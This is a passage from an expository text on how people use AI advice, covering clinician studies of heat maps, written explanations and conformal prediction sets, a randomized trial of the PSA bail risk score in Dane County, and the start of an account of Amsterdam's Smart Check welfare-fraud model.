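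*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists two methods that failed the test, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakens this conclusion. It used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The outcome of the test therefore depends on the images as well as the method. If a photograph contains a single object, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight.

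Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a map that depends on the weights still shows only which areas of the image affected the network's output. If the map highlights a dark border, a doctor has to guess which feature of the border mattered and whether it counted for or against melanoma.

### A biased model with explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps help clinicians recognize a bad model. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Two descriptions had no AI predictions, to establish a baseline, and six included a model's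 predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Baseline accuracy was 73.0 percent, and the table gives the change from it in percentage points.

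| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The difference was about 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest benefit is still possible. But even a 7.2-point benefit would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

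A heat map seems badly suited to revealing this fault. A patient's age has no single location on a chest X-ray, so the doctor would have to notice that a highlighted region was medically odd and infer that the model was picking up age. An auditor could find the bias much more easily by comparing predictions for older and younger patients.

### Lay people and primary-care doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) compared four displays of an AI's prediction. One showed only the prediction and the AI's confidence, one added a Grad-CAM heat map, one added similar past images with the same label, and one added a written explanation.

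In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The lay people were right 69.7 percent of the time without the AI and 75.8 percent with it. The table shows how their accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
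|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice both increase with each step down the table. The displays seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when it was wrong. The overall differences between displays were not significant, but written explanations did significantly more harm than plain predictions when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035).

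The last column therefore depends on how often the AI was right. For written explanations it is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7. If the AI had been right on only half the photographs and people had reacted in the same way, written explanations would have gone from the best display in the study to the worst, lowering accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 3 for plain predictions. Plain predictions do better than written explanations, by the same calculation, when the AI is right less than about 58 percent of the time.

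The written explanations also had a problem with faithfulness, because GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote them for predictions made by a different network. It could describe features that fitted a prediction, but it could not identify what had determined it. When the network wrongly classified one harmless mole as a melanoma, the text cited the mole's asymmetry, a standard warning sign. Xu and colleagues found few invented features, but many that were only partly present or hard to see.

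The second experiment gave 153 primary-care doctors a harder task. They typed in their three most likely diagnoses for each photograph, and the AI was correct about 79 percent of the time. Without AI advice, the doctors' first choice was correct in 11.5 percent of cases. AI advice raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33 percent. Predictions alone helped most and written explanations least, but the 8-point gap between them was not significant (p = 0.268). Zewe's university press account, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, states that clinicians did best with a prediction alone but does not mention that the gap was not significant.

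Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them. Another explanation is that they had little accuracy to lose, because they started out right on only about one photograph in nine. Accuracy would also stay the same if a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The researchers' measure of deference has a similar weakness. They classified participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would have a 78 percent chance of counting as deferential after seeing two wrong AI predictions (0.885²). The measure therefore partly reflects low skill, which may be one reason deferential participants also did worse before they saw any advice. This overlap also weakens the comparison with 320 medical students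 on the same task, more of whom counted as deferential.

The doctors under-relied on the AI. If they had copied its answer every time, their first choice would have been right more than twice as often. About 60 percent had the correct diagnosis among their three choices, but many of them did not rank it first.

One clear advantage of written explanations was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, wrong written explanations made this match worse. But AI can also mislead physicians. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both of the effects named in its title.

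### Physicians who kept trusting a wrong label

Clinicians who use a system for months might learn from experience where it fails. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments that used no images or explanations.

In the first, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. They read that an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, they saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered in both groups.

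The physicians treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' decisions made the label seem more accurate than it was. At those treatment rates, about 65 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48 percent of the others, only because more of them got the drug. The sepsis alert had a related problem, since staff who acted on it changed the outcomes it was supposed to predict.

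To recognize that the label was misleading, a physician had to compare treated patients in the two groups. The average physician had about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, so the margin of error on the difference in recovery rates was roughly 28 percentage points. A physician who initially had some trust in the AI could reasonably still think that the drug worked a little better in one group.

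The physicians' errors in the second experiment are harder to excuse. The drug had no effect, since 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 in "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 in the others, when the correct rating was 0. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, which was enough to rule out effects that large.

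But most of this second error may have nothing to do with AI. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and neither experiment had a group that saw no labels. The effect of the AI is the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. Vinas and colleagues add that physicians who know nothing about the disease might sensibly defer to a system they assume someone has tested. The instructions did not mention whether anyone had. On a ward, a doctor would know more about the disease, but she would rarely see the outcome right after each decision.

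### Showing how far to trust a prediction

A designer can also tell the user how reliable a prediction is instead of giving reasons for it. The obvious way is to show a probability, which works if it is calibrated or users learn to correct it.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn such a correction. In 50 rounds, 200 participants judged whether an AI's answer was right. They had nothing useful to go on except its stated confidence, and they found out after each round whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, they were right 55 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and 87 percent in the last ten. The researchers describe what people learned with the equation

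log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

The correction has the same form as the line an analyst fits to recalibrate a sepsis score. In the model, a simulated participant adjusts the line's parameters, b and w, after each round in proportion to the error in the last judgement. The correction was much harder to learn when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44 percent of participants in that condition failed to learn it. Doctors seldom get feedback within seconds, so a hospital should not count on them to make even the easier correction.

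Another option is to state how accurate the system has been. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, compared five ways of doing this with 272 participants. Stating the overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but stating the accuracy on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. This is probably because an overall figure is the same for every patient, so it can't help a doctor decide which predictions to reject. If a system is right on 90 percent of all moles but 60 percent of moles under a fingernail, a doctor examining a mark under a nail needs the second figure. The participants did not report understanding the system any better, so asking users whether a display helped them may miss its effect.

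### Prediction sets

A system can also name several possible diagnoses and guarantee how often the right one will be among them. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the outputs of any model:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, say 10 percent, and collect n images with known diagnoses that nobody used to train the model, say 99.
2. For each image, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
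3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85, or 15 percent.

If the model gives a new patient 50 percent for eczema, 30 for psoriasis, 12 for ringworm and 8 for Lyme disease, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. If it gives eczema 95 percent, the set contains only eczema. The doctor can tell from a larger set that the model is less certain.

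The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof's only assumption is that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones. Her score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set contains her true diagnosis whenever her score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of at least 90 percent. This guarantee holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, although a poor model produces large, unhelpful sets.

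The guarantee is an average over patients. Among 1,000 patients, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 95 percent of the 800 with light skin and 70 percent of the 200 with dark skin, and still average 90 percent overall. A hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough images. The guarantee also stops holding if the patients change, as they did for the sepsis model during the pandemic.

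Trials suggest that people can use these sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee, so the varying size seems to carry useful information. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results. On easy images, sets did no better than showing the AI's top answer or its top few, and sometimes did worse. They helped most with images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were small.

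Neither trial tested doctors with patients, and a doctor may need the probability of each diagnosis as well as the set. For example, she needs the probabilities when the set contains five rashes with different treatments. She can do without them when it contains a harmless mole and a melanoma, because she will probably order a biopsy whichever is more likely.

### When explanations helped

Some studies of specialists do find a benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system trained on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated. The system detects features that dermatologists use, marks their locations, and diagnoses a melanoma if it finds at least two. This final step is interpretable, like the addition in the seizure score, although a network still determines whether each feature is present.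 In a three-phase study with 116 clinicians, the explanations raised trust and confidence but did not make diagnoses significantly more accurate than the predictions alone did.

A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find that the same 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013). The gain was unrelated to their experience.

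In the head-scan study, annotations reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance, mainly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Yesil Science gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis when the AI's annotated advice was right, compared with no AI, so the figure includes the benefit of the prediction itself. A reader who is right 80 percent of the time alone would be right about 88 percent of the time with correct annotated advice.

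In both studies, the explanation pointed to something the reader could check for herself. A circle around a small bleed shows a radiologist where to look again, so she can check whether there is a bleed. The heat maps in the study by Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians no comparable way to check whether a model was relying on age.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of alternative diagnoses, a format they already knew, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

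Explanations can also make some people perform worse without the average showing it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested explanations with clinicians who estimated the age of a pregnancy from images. On average, the explanations increased confidence without significantly improving accuracy, but some clinicians did worse with them.

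### Comparing the pair with the better partner

The invented radiologist did better with the AI than without it, but slightly worse than the AI alone, which is the usual result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (standardized difference −0.23). The losses were in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Explanations made no significant difference. Vinas and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that people and AI do better together than either does alone, which is close to the opposite of its average result.

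The lay people in the dermatology study fit the pattern, scoring 69.7 percent alone and 75.8 percent with the AI, while the AI alone scored 83.3 percent. If a clinician has to make the diagnosis anyway, the relevant comparison is with a clinician who has no AI, and most of these studies show a gain. The comparison with the AI alone matters if a hospital is considering letting it sort some scans without a reader. Even then, experiments may underrate clinicians, who often can't see the patient's history or examine the patient in these tests.

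Later reviews have not found a consistent benefit either. In the systematic review that includes the neurosurgeons, only 15.7 percent of the studies had a low risk of bias. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 found that an intervention such as an explanation made reliance more appropriate, 5 found that it made reliance less appropriate, and 6 found no clear effect.

### Answering before seeing the advice

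A commit-first interface makes the clinician record a diagnosis before it shows her the AI's. This is meant to make her look at the image properly and weigh the advice against her own view. In the interviews reported in *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians preferred to finish their own assessment and then use the system's recommendation to question it.

The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's coefficients no longer put people at a disadvantage when they wrote down their own estimate first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three interfaces meant to make people think harder, including one that asked for an answer first, on 199 participants. As a group, the three interfaces reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest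 ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Some answered before seeing it, and others saw it from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, among lay people (p = 0.650) and doctors (p = 0.572). Showing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among doctors, 19 points, came with written explanations. Xu and colleagues call their results clear evidence for having clinicians answer first, which seems too strong given the similar accuracy and the problems with their measure of deference.

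Answering first can also increase under-reliance, because people may defend a diagnosis once they have written it down. Answering first might therefore do more harm than good in a hospital where doctors already reject too much good advice. To counter this, a system could give more detail only when the doctor's answer differs from its own, as Xu and colleagues suggest, for example by showing the features that support each diagnosis.

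Recording the first answer could also help a hospital check how its doctors rely on the AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a survey in which clinicians judged a chest X-ray for a collapsed lung, then saw the AI's annotation and stated whether it changed their decision about a further scan. A hospital that recorded the same information in daily practice could fill in the reliance table with its own cases once the true diagnoses were known, and see whether its doctors get more diagnoses wrong by following the system or by overruling it.

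## A randomized trial of risk scores given to a bail judge

Researchers can't check a bail decision against a known correct answer, as they can when they test doctors on stored scans, because the judge's decision changes what the defendant can do afterwards. Researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab partly got around this problem by running a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received a risk score in a random half of hearings and decided the other half without one. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, describes the trial as the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

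The hearing takes place soon after an arrest. A judicial officer, whom the county calls a commissioner, orders either a signature bond, which requires no money, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. This choice does not fully determine who goes home, because some people pay the bail and some with signature bonds stay in jail at the request of immigration officials or another authority.

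### Nine factors, three scores and a recommendation

The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers completed in 2013 with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. According to the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), they wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the United States and would not require an interview with the defendant. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts, lists its nine factors:

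- age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending
- earlier misdemeanor convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

The PSA scores a person's risk of missing a court date and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of arrest for violence. It does not use race or gender as inputs.

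Unlike the COMPAS formula, the PSA's points are public. Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for theft. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year. NACDL's *PSA Scoring Grids*, which defence lawyers can use to check a score, give him these points:

| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
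| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction, a misdemeanor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |

A fixed table then converts the first two totals to the six-point scales and the third to a yes or no. The scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning them into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. The formula, called the Decision-Making Framework (DMF) in Dane County, combines the scores with local laws, policies and resources. The same 22-year-old could therefore get a recommendation for a signature bond in one county and for cash bail in the next.

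### The outcomes nobody sees

PBS Wisconsin describes a 2018 hearing in Dane County for a man who faced several misdemeanor charges and had missed court once before. The PSA recommended a signature bond, and the commissioner, who called the case a "close call", agreed. The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but a little more than two months after that, he broke the promise he had made under the bond.

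At least everyone could see how the man behaved on a signature bond. If the commissioner had set cash bail and he had stayed in jail, nobody would know. Nor would they know if he had paid and gone home, because having his own money at stake might have changed his behaviour.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker's own choices determine which cases get an outcome. The four possible results of a bail decision show what is missing:

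| | Would be arrested again on a signature bond | Would not be arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a signature bond | False negative, visible | True negative, visible |
| Judge sets cash bail | True positive, hidden | False positive, hidden |

An analyst who fills in the hidden row by looking at similar people who got signature bonds may get it wrong, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the records, such as a relative in the courtroom who offered to drive the defendant to his next hearing.

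### What randomization recovers

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomized trial can still measure how much a score changes the judge's errors. An invented trial with 1,000 people in each group illustrates the method.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 600 | 620 |
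| Cash bail, outcome hidden | 250 | 240 |

1. The false negatives are visible. There are 150 without the score and 140 with it, so the score prevents 10.
2. Let N be the number of people in a group who would not be arrested again on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but a coin flip formed the groups, so N is the same in both apart from chance.
3. Each of these N people got either a signature bond, which makes them a true negative, or cash bail, which makes them a false positive. The judge alone therefore made N − 600 false positives, and the judge with the score made N − 620.
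4. Subtracting one from the other removes N and leaves 20 fewer false positives.
5. The score therefore prevents 30 errors per 1,000 people, or 3 percentage points.

Trying two values of N confirms this.

| | Errors, judge alone | Errors, judge with score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 700 | 150 + 100 = 250 | 140 + 80 = 220 | 30 |
| N = 800 | 150 + 200 = 350 | 140 + 180 = 320 | 30 |

The judge's actual error rate could be 25 percent or 35 percent, and the trial cannot determine which. It can only measure the change. If a false positive costs ℓ times as much as a false negative, the general formula is

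change in cost = change in false negatives − ℓ × change in true negatives,

and both terms on the right are visible.

The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which is doubtful in Dane County. Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) notes that prosecutors and defence lawyers also received the printout, and a lawyer might have mentioned the score in front of the defendant. MDRC (2023), a research organization that studied the county's pretrial services, reports that caseworkers had the scores too. If they supervised high scorers more closely, some defendants would have behaved differently on the same signature bond.

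The calculation also assumes that scores in earlier cases do not influence later decisions. A judge who sees the PSA at every other hearing may learn what it emphasizes and apply that to cases without a score, which would make the two groups look more alike. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest to make such spillovers less likely, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with no spillovers. But even with this restriction, a judge could still learn how the tool works in general.

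### Why an algorithm acting alone can only be bounded

The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined the decision. Researchers know what the PSA would have recommended in every case, but when it recommended release and the judge did not release the person, they don't know how that person would have behaved if released.

Suppose the algorithm in the invented trial recommends a signature bond for 650 people in each group.

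| Algorithm recommends a signature bond | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 90 | 95 |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 470 | 500 |
| Cash bail, outcome hidden | 90 | 55 |

Because the groups are alike, the analyst can take the most informative figure from each row. At least 95 of the 650 would be arrested again, and at least 500 would not. So between 95 and 150 would be arrested again, and these are the algorithm's false negatives.

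If the algorithm has 95 false negatives, it has 55 fewer than the judge alone, who had 150. It also has 45 more false positives, because it has 555 true negatives and the judge had 600. Overall, it makes 10 fewer errors. If the algorithm has 150 false negatives, the same number as the judge, it has 100 more false positives. The trial can therefore establish only that the algorithm would make between 10 fewer and 100 more errors per 1,000 people than the judge alone.

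The range would be narrower if the judge had agreed with the algorithm more often, because fewer outcomes would be unknown. The method also works for any other rule that an analyst can apply to the recorded cases, including one devised after the trial began.

### Small changes in the judge's decisions

The 2025 analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. About 25 percent of the people were arrested for a new crime before their case ended. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a preprint with the same title, give the numbers behind this comparison of the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations:

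| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9 percent of cases without seeing it and in 75.5 percent after seeing it. This increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is probably real. The use of cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 percent without the score and 25.6 percent with it, so the score seems to have mainly changed who got cash bail.

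These changes did not measurably improve the decisions. The score had no significant effect on the misclassification rate, false negatives or false positives.

The PSA alone would have been harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and even the lower bound on its false positives (unnecessary cash bail) was significantly above the judge's. Its overall misclassification rate was significantly higher than the judge's only among non-white arrestees. The paper states that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge, but this is better supported for unnecessary cash bail than for errors in general.

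The comparison therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge alone is clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. By the threshold formula from the screening example, someone who holds a ratio of 1.78 would set cash bail only for people whose risk of a new arrest exceeds 64 percent (1.78/2.78). At lower ratios, including all those that treat the new arrest as the worse error, the data do not clearly show which option is better, although the test did not favor the PSA alone at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

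The preprint also gives cut-offs of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The one for violent crime is much lower, probably because only 5 percent of people were arrested for violence, so nearly everyone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail would count as a false positive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to decide each case. It too would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Much stronger models exist now, so this result is weak evidence of how a current one would decide.

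All these results come from interim data on about 40 percent of the trial's cases, although the paper appeared in September 2025. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

### The final report

The final report had come out in January 2024, and its summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), agrees with the interim analysis wherever the two overlap. The score moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. The summary illustrates this with people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest:

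| Decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The score did not significantly change any of the outcomes. New arrests occurred in 27 percent of cases without the score and 28 percent with it. The trial also found no effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. The summary does not report misclassification rates or compare the judge with the PSA acting alone, so it neither confirms nor contradicts those parts of the 2025 paper.

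Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Among people out of jail for at least a day, the share who missed a court date rose only modestly with the score. But selective labels weaken this evidence. If the judge released high scorers mainly when they seemed reliable, the PSA would look less informative than it was.

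The other explanation is that bail did little. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail. Among people with a score of 5, the printout led the judge to set cash bail instead of a signature bond for 13 in every 100. If cash bail deterred 5 percent of those 13, it would prevent less than one new arrest per 100 people. The full trial had roughly 4,700 cases, judging by the 40 percent figure, and could not have detected an effect that small.

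The estimate also shows a weakness in the misclassification rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have been arrested again on a signature bond. They acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what the person would do on cash bail. If someone would commit the same crime after paying bail, the decision counts as a true positive but does not prevent the crime. A score could therefore reduce the judge's measured errors without reducing crime.

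By the time of the final report, judges in the county had been receiving the PSA for all defendants in custody since January 2020.

### How judges elsewhere used scores

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found a larger but short-lived effect in Texas. Travis County introduced risk assessment overnight, and the study compared defendants on either side of that date. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

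Dane County's results are averages over two and a half years. If the judge had followed the PSA closely at first and then lost interest, we couldn't see that change in the average. Comparing the two groups separately in each period of a few months could reveal it.

Judges have also changed their sentencing in response to risk scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people convicted of felonies got longer sentences if their scores were high and shorter if they were low. This influence also seems to have faded. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes evidence that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first got the tool but relied on it less later. A report from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk assessment had little or no effect on incarceration rates in two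 states, even though the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others.

The more favorable reports are harder to interpret. APPR states that using the PSA together with other improvements is associated with better pretrial outcomes. But Dane County also shortened the wait for a first hearing and expanded text-message reminders of court dates around the time of the trial. A before-and-after comparison would mix any benefit from these changes with the effect of the PSA, whereas both groups in the randomized trial experienced them. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* has a similar difficulty because it examines a package of reforms in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Arnold Ventures' *New data ohio validates psa impact* announced good results from Lucas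 County, Ohio, but the article now carries a note that the results it relied on could not be reproduced. The foundation then commissioned an independent analysis of a larger sample.

The general evidence is not strong. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judges, cites a review that rated the overall strength of its evidence as low because more than half of its studies had a serious risk of bias.

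### Why the score might not have helped

The local formula may recommend cash bail at too low a risk, which would lead to poor advice even if the scores rank people reasonably well. The county could examine this without a new trial by applying a milder formula to the recorded cases and recalculating the bounds. If the bounds showed far fewer false positives and few extra false negatives, the formula would be the main problem. If no formula based on the three scores did well, the problem would be the scores themselves.

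The judge may also have already known most of the information the PSA provided. In cases where he did not see it, his decision matched its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce about 57 percent agreement, given how often each chose cash bail, so the judge and the PSA overlapped only somewhat. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a British study in which simple rules based on a few cues accurately reproduced bail decisions. If a judge already relies on the same few facts about a defendant's record, a score calculated from that record will add little.

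The third possibility is selective overriding. When the judge saw the printout, he rejected 48 percent of the recommendations for cash bail but only 11 percent of those for a signature bond. This leniency probably avoided some unnecessary cash bail, given how many false positives the PSA would have produced alone. But the judge was no better at choosing which recommendations to reject when he could see them than when he could not. Many participants in the reader studies also had difficulty choosing which AI advice to reject.

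Some overrides have nothing to do with predicting risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that judges also considered defendants' age, gender and race, and that strictly following the Virginia tool would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other people's. A judge may think youth is a reason for mercy even though it raises the score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. Overriding can also reflect skill. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which are not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

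A trial with three groups of cases could separate some of these causes. The judge would get nothing in the first group, the three scores in the second, and the scores with the recommendation in the third. If the scores alone reduced errors but adding the recommendation cancelled the benefit, the county should rewrite its formula. If neither version changed the errors, the judge probably already had the information or could not tell when to use it. Having him record a provisional decision before he opened the printout would help distinguish these two explanations, because the researchers could see which decisions the score changed.

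## Amsterdam's explainable welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested its model for screening welfare applications first on old applications, where a wrong flag had no consequences, and then on live ones. The city stopped after the live test. The Dane County trial, by contrast, used a coin flip to compare decisions with and without a score.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigated.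 Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer and More* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

Dutch officials had reason to be careful. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, an algorithm helped select parents for fraud checks, and nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the law behind SyRI did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy.

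### Fifteen features and a long consultation

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of additive model as in the pneumonia case. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The model labelled an application worth investigating if the applicant's score was above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and it tried to avoid features such as postal codes that could stand in for ethnic background.

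The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. According to *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account published on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council also considered year of birth a discriminatory risk factor and objected to the lack of democratic control.

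The city removed age and some other features but continued with the project. The elected city council did not learn of the project until March 2023, the same month officials had scheduled the live pilot for.

### Labels that came from earlier judgements

The training data covered 3,400 past investigations, each labelled with what city staff had concluded. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

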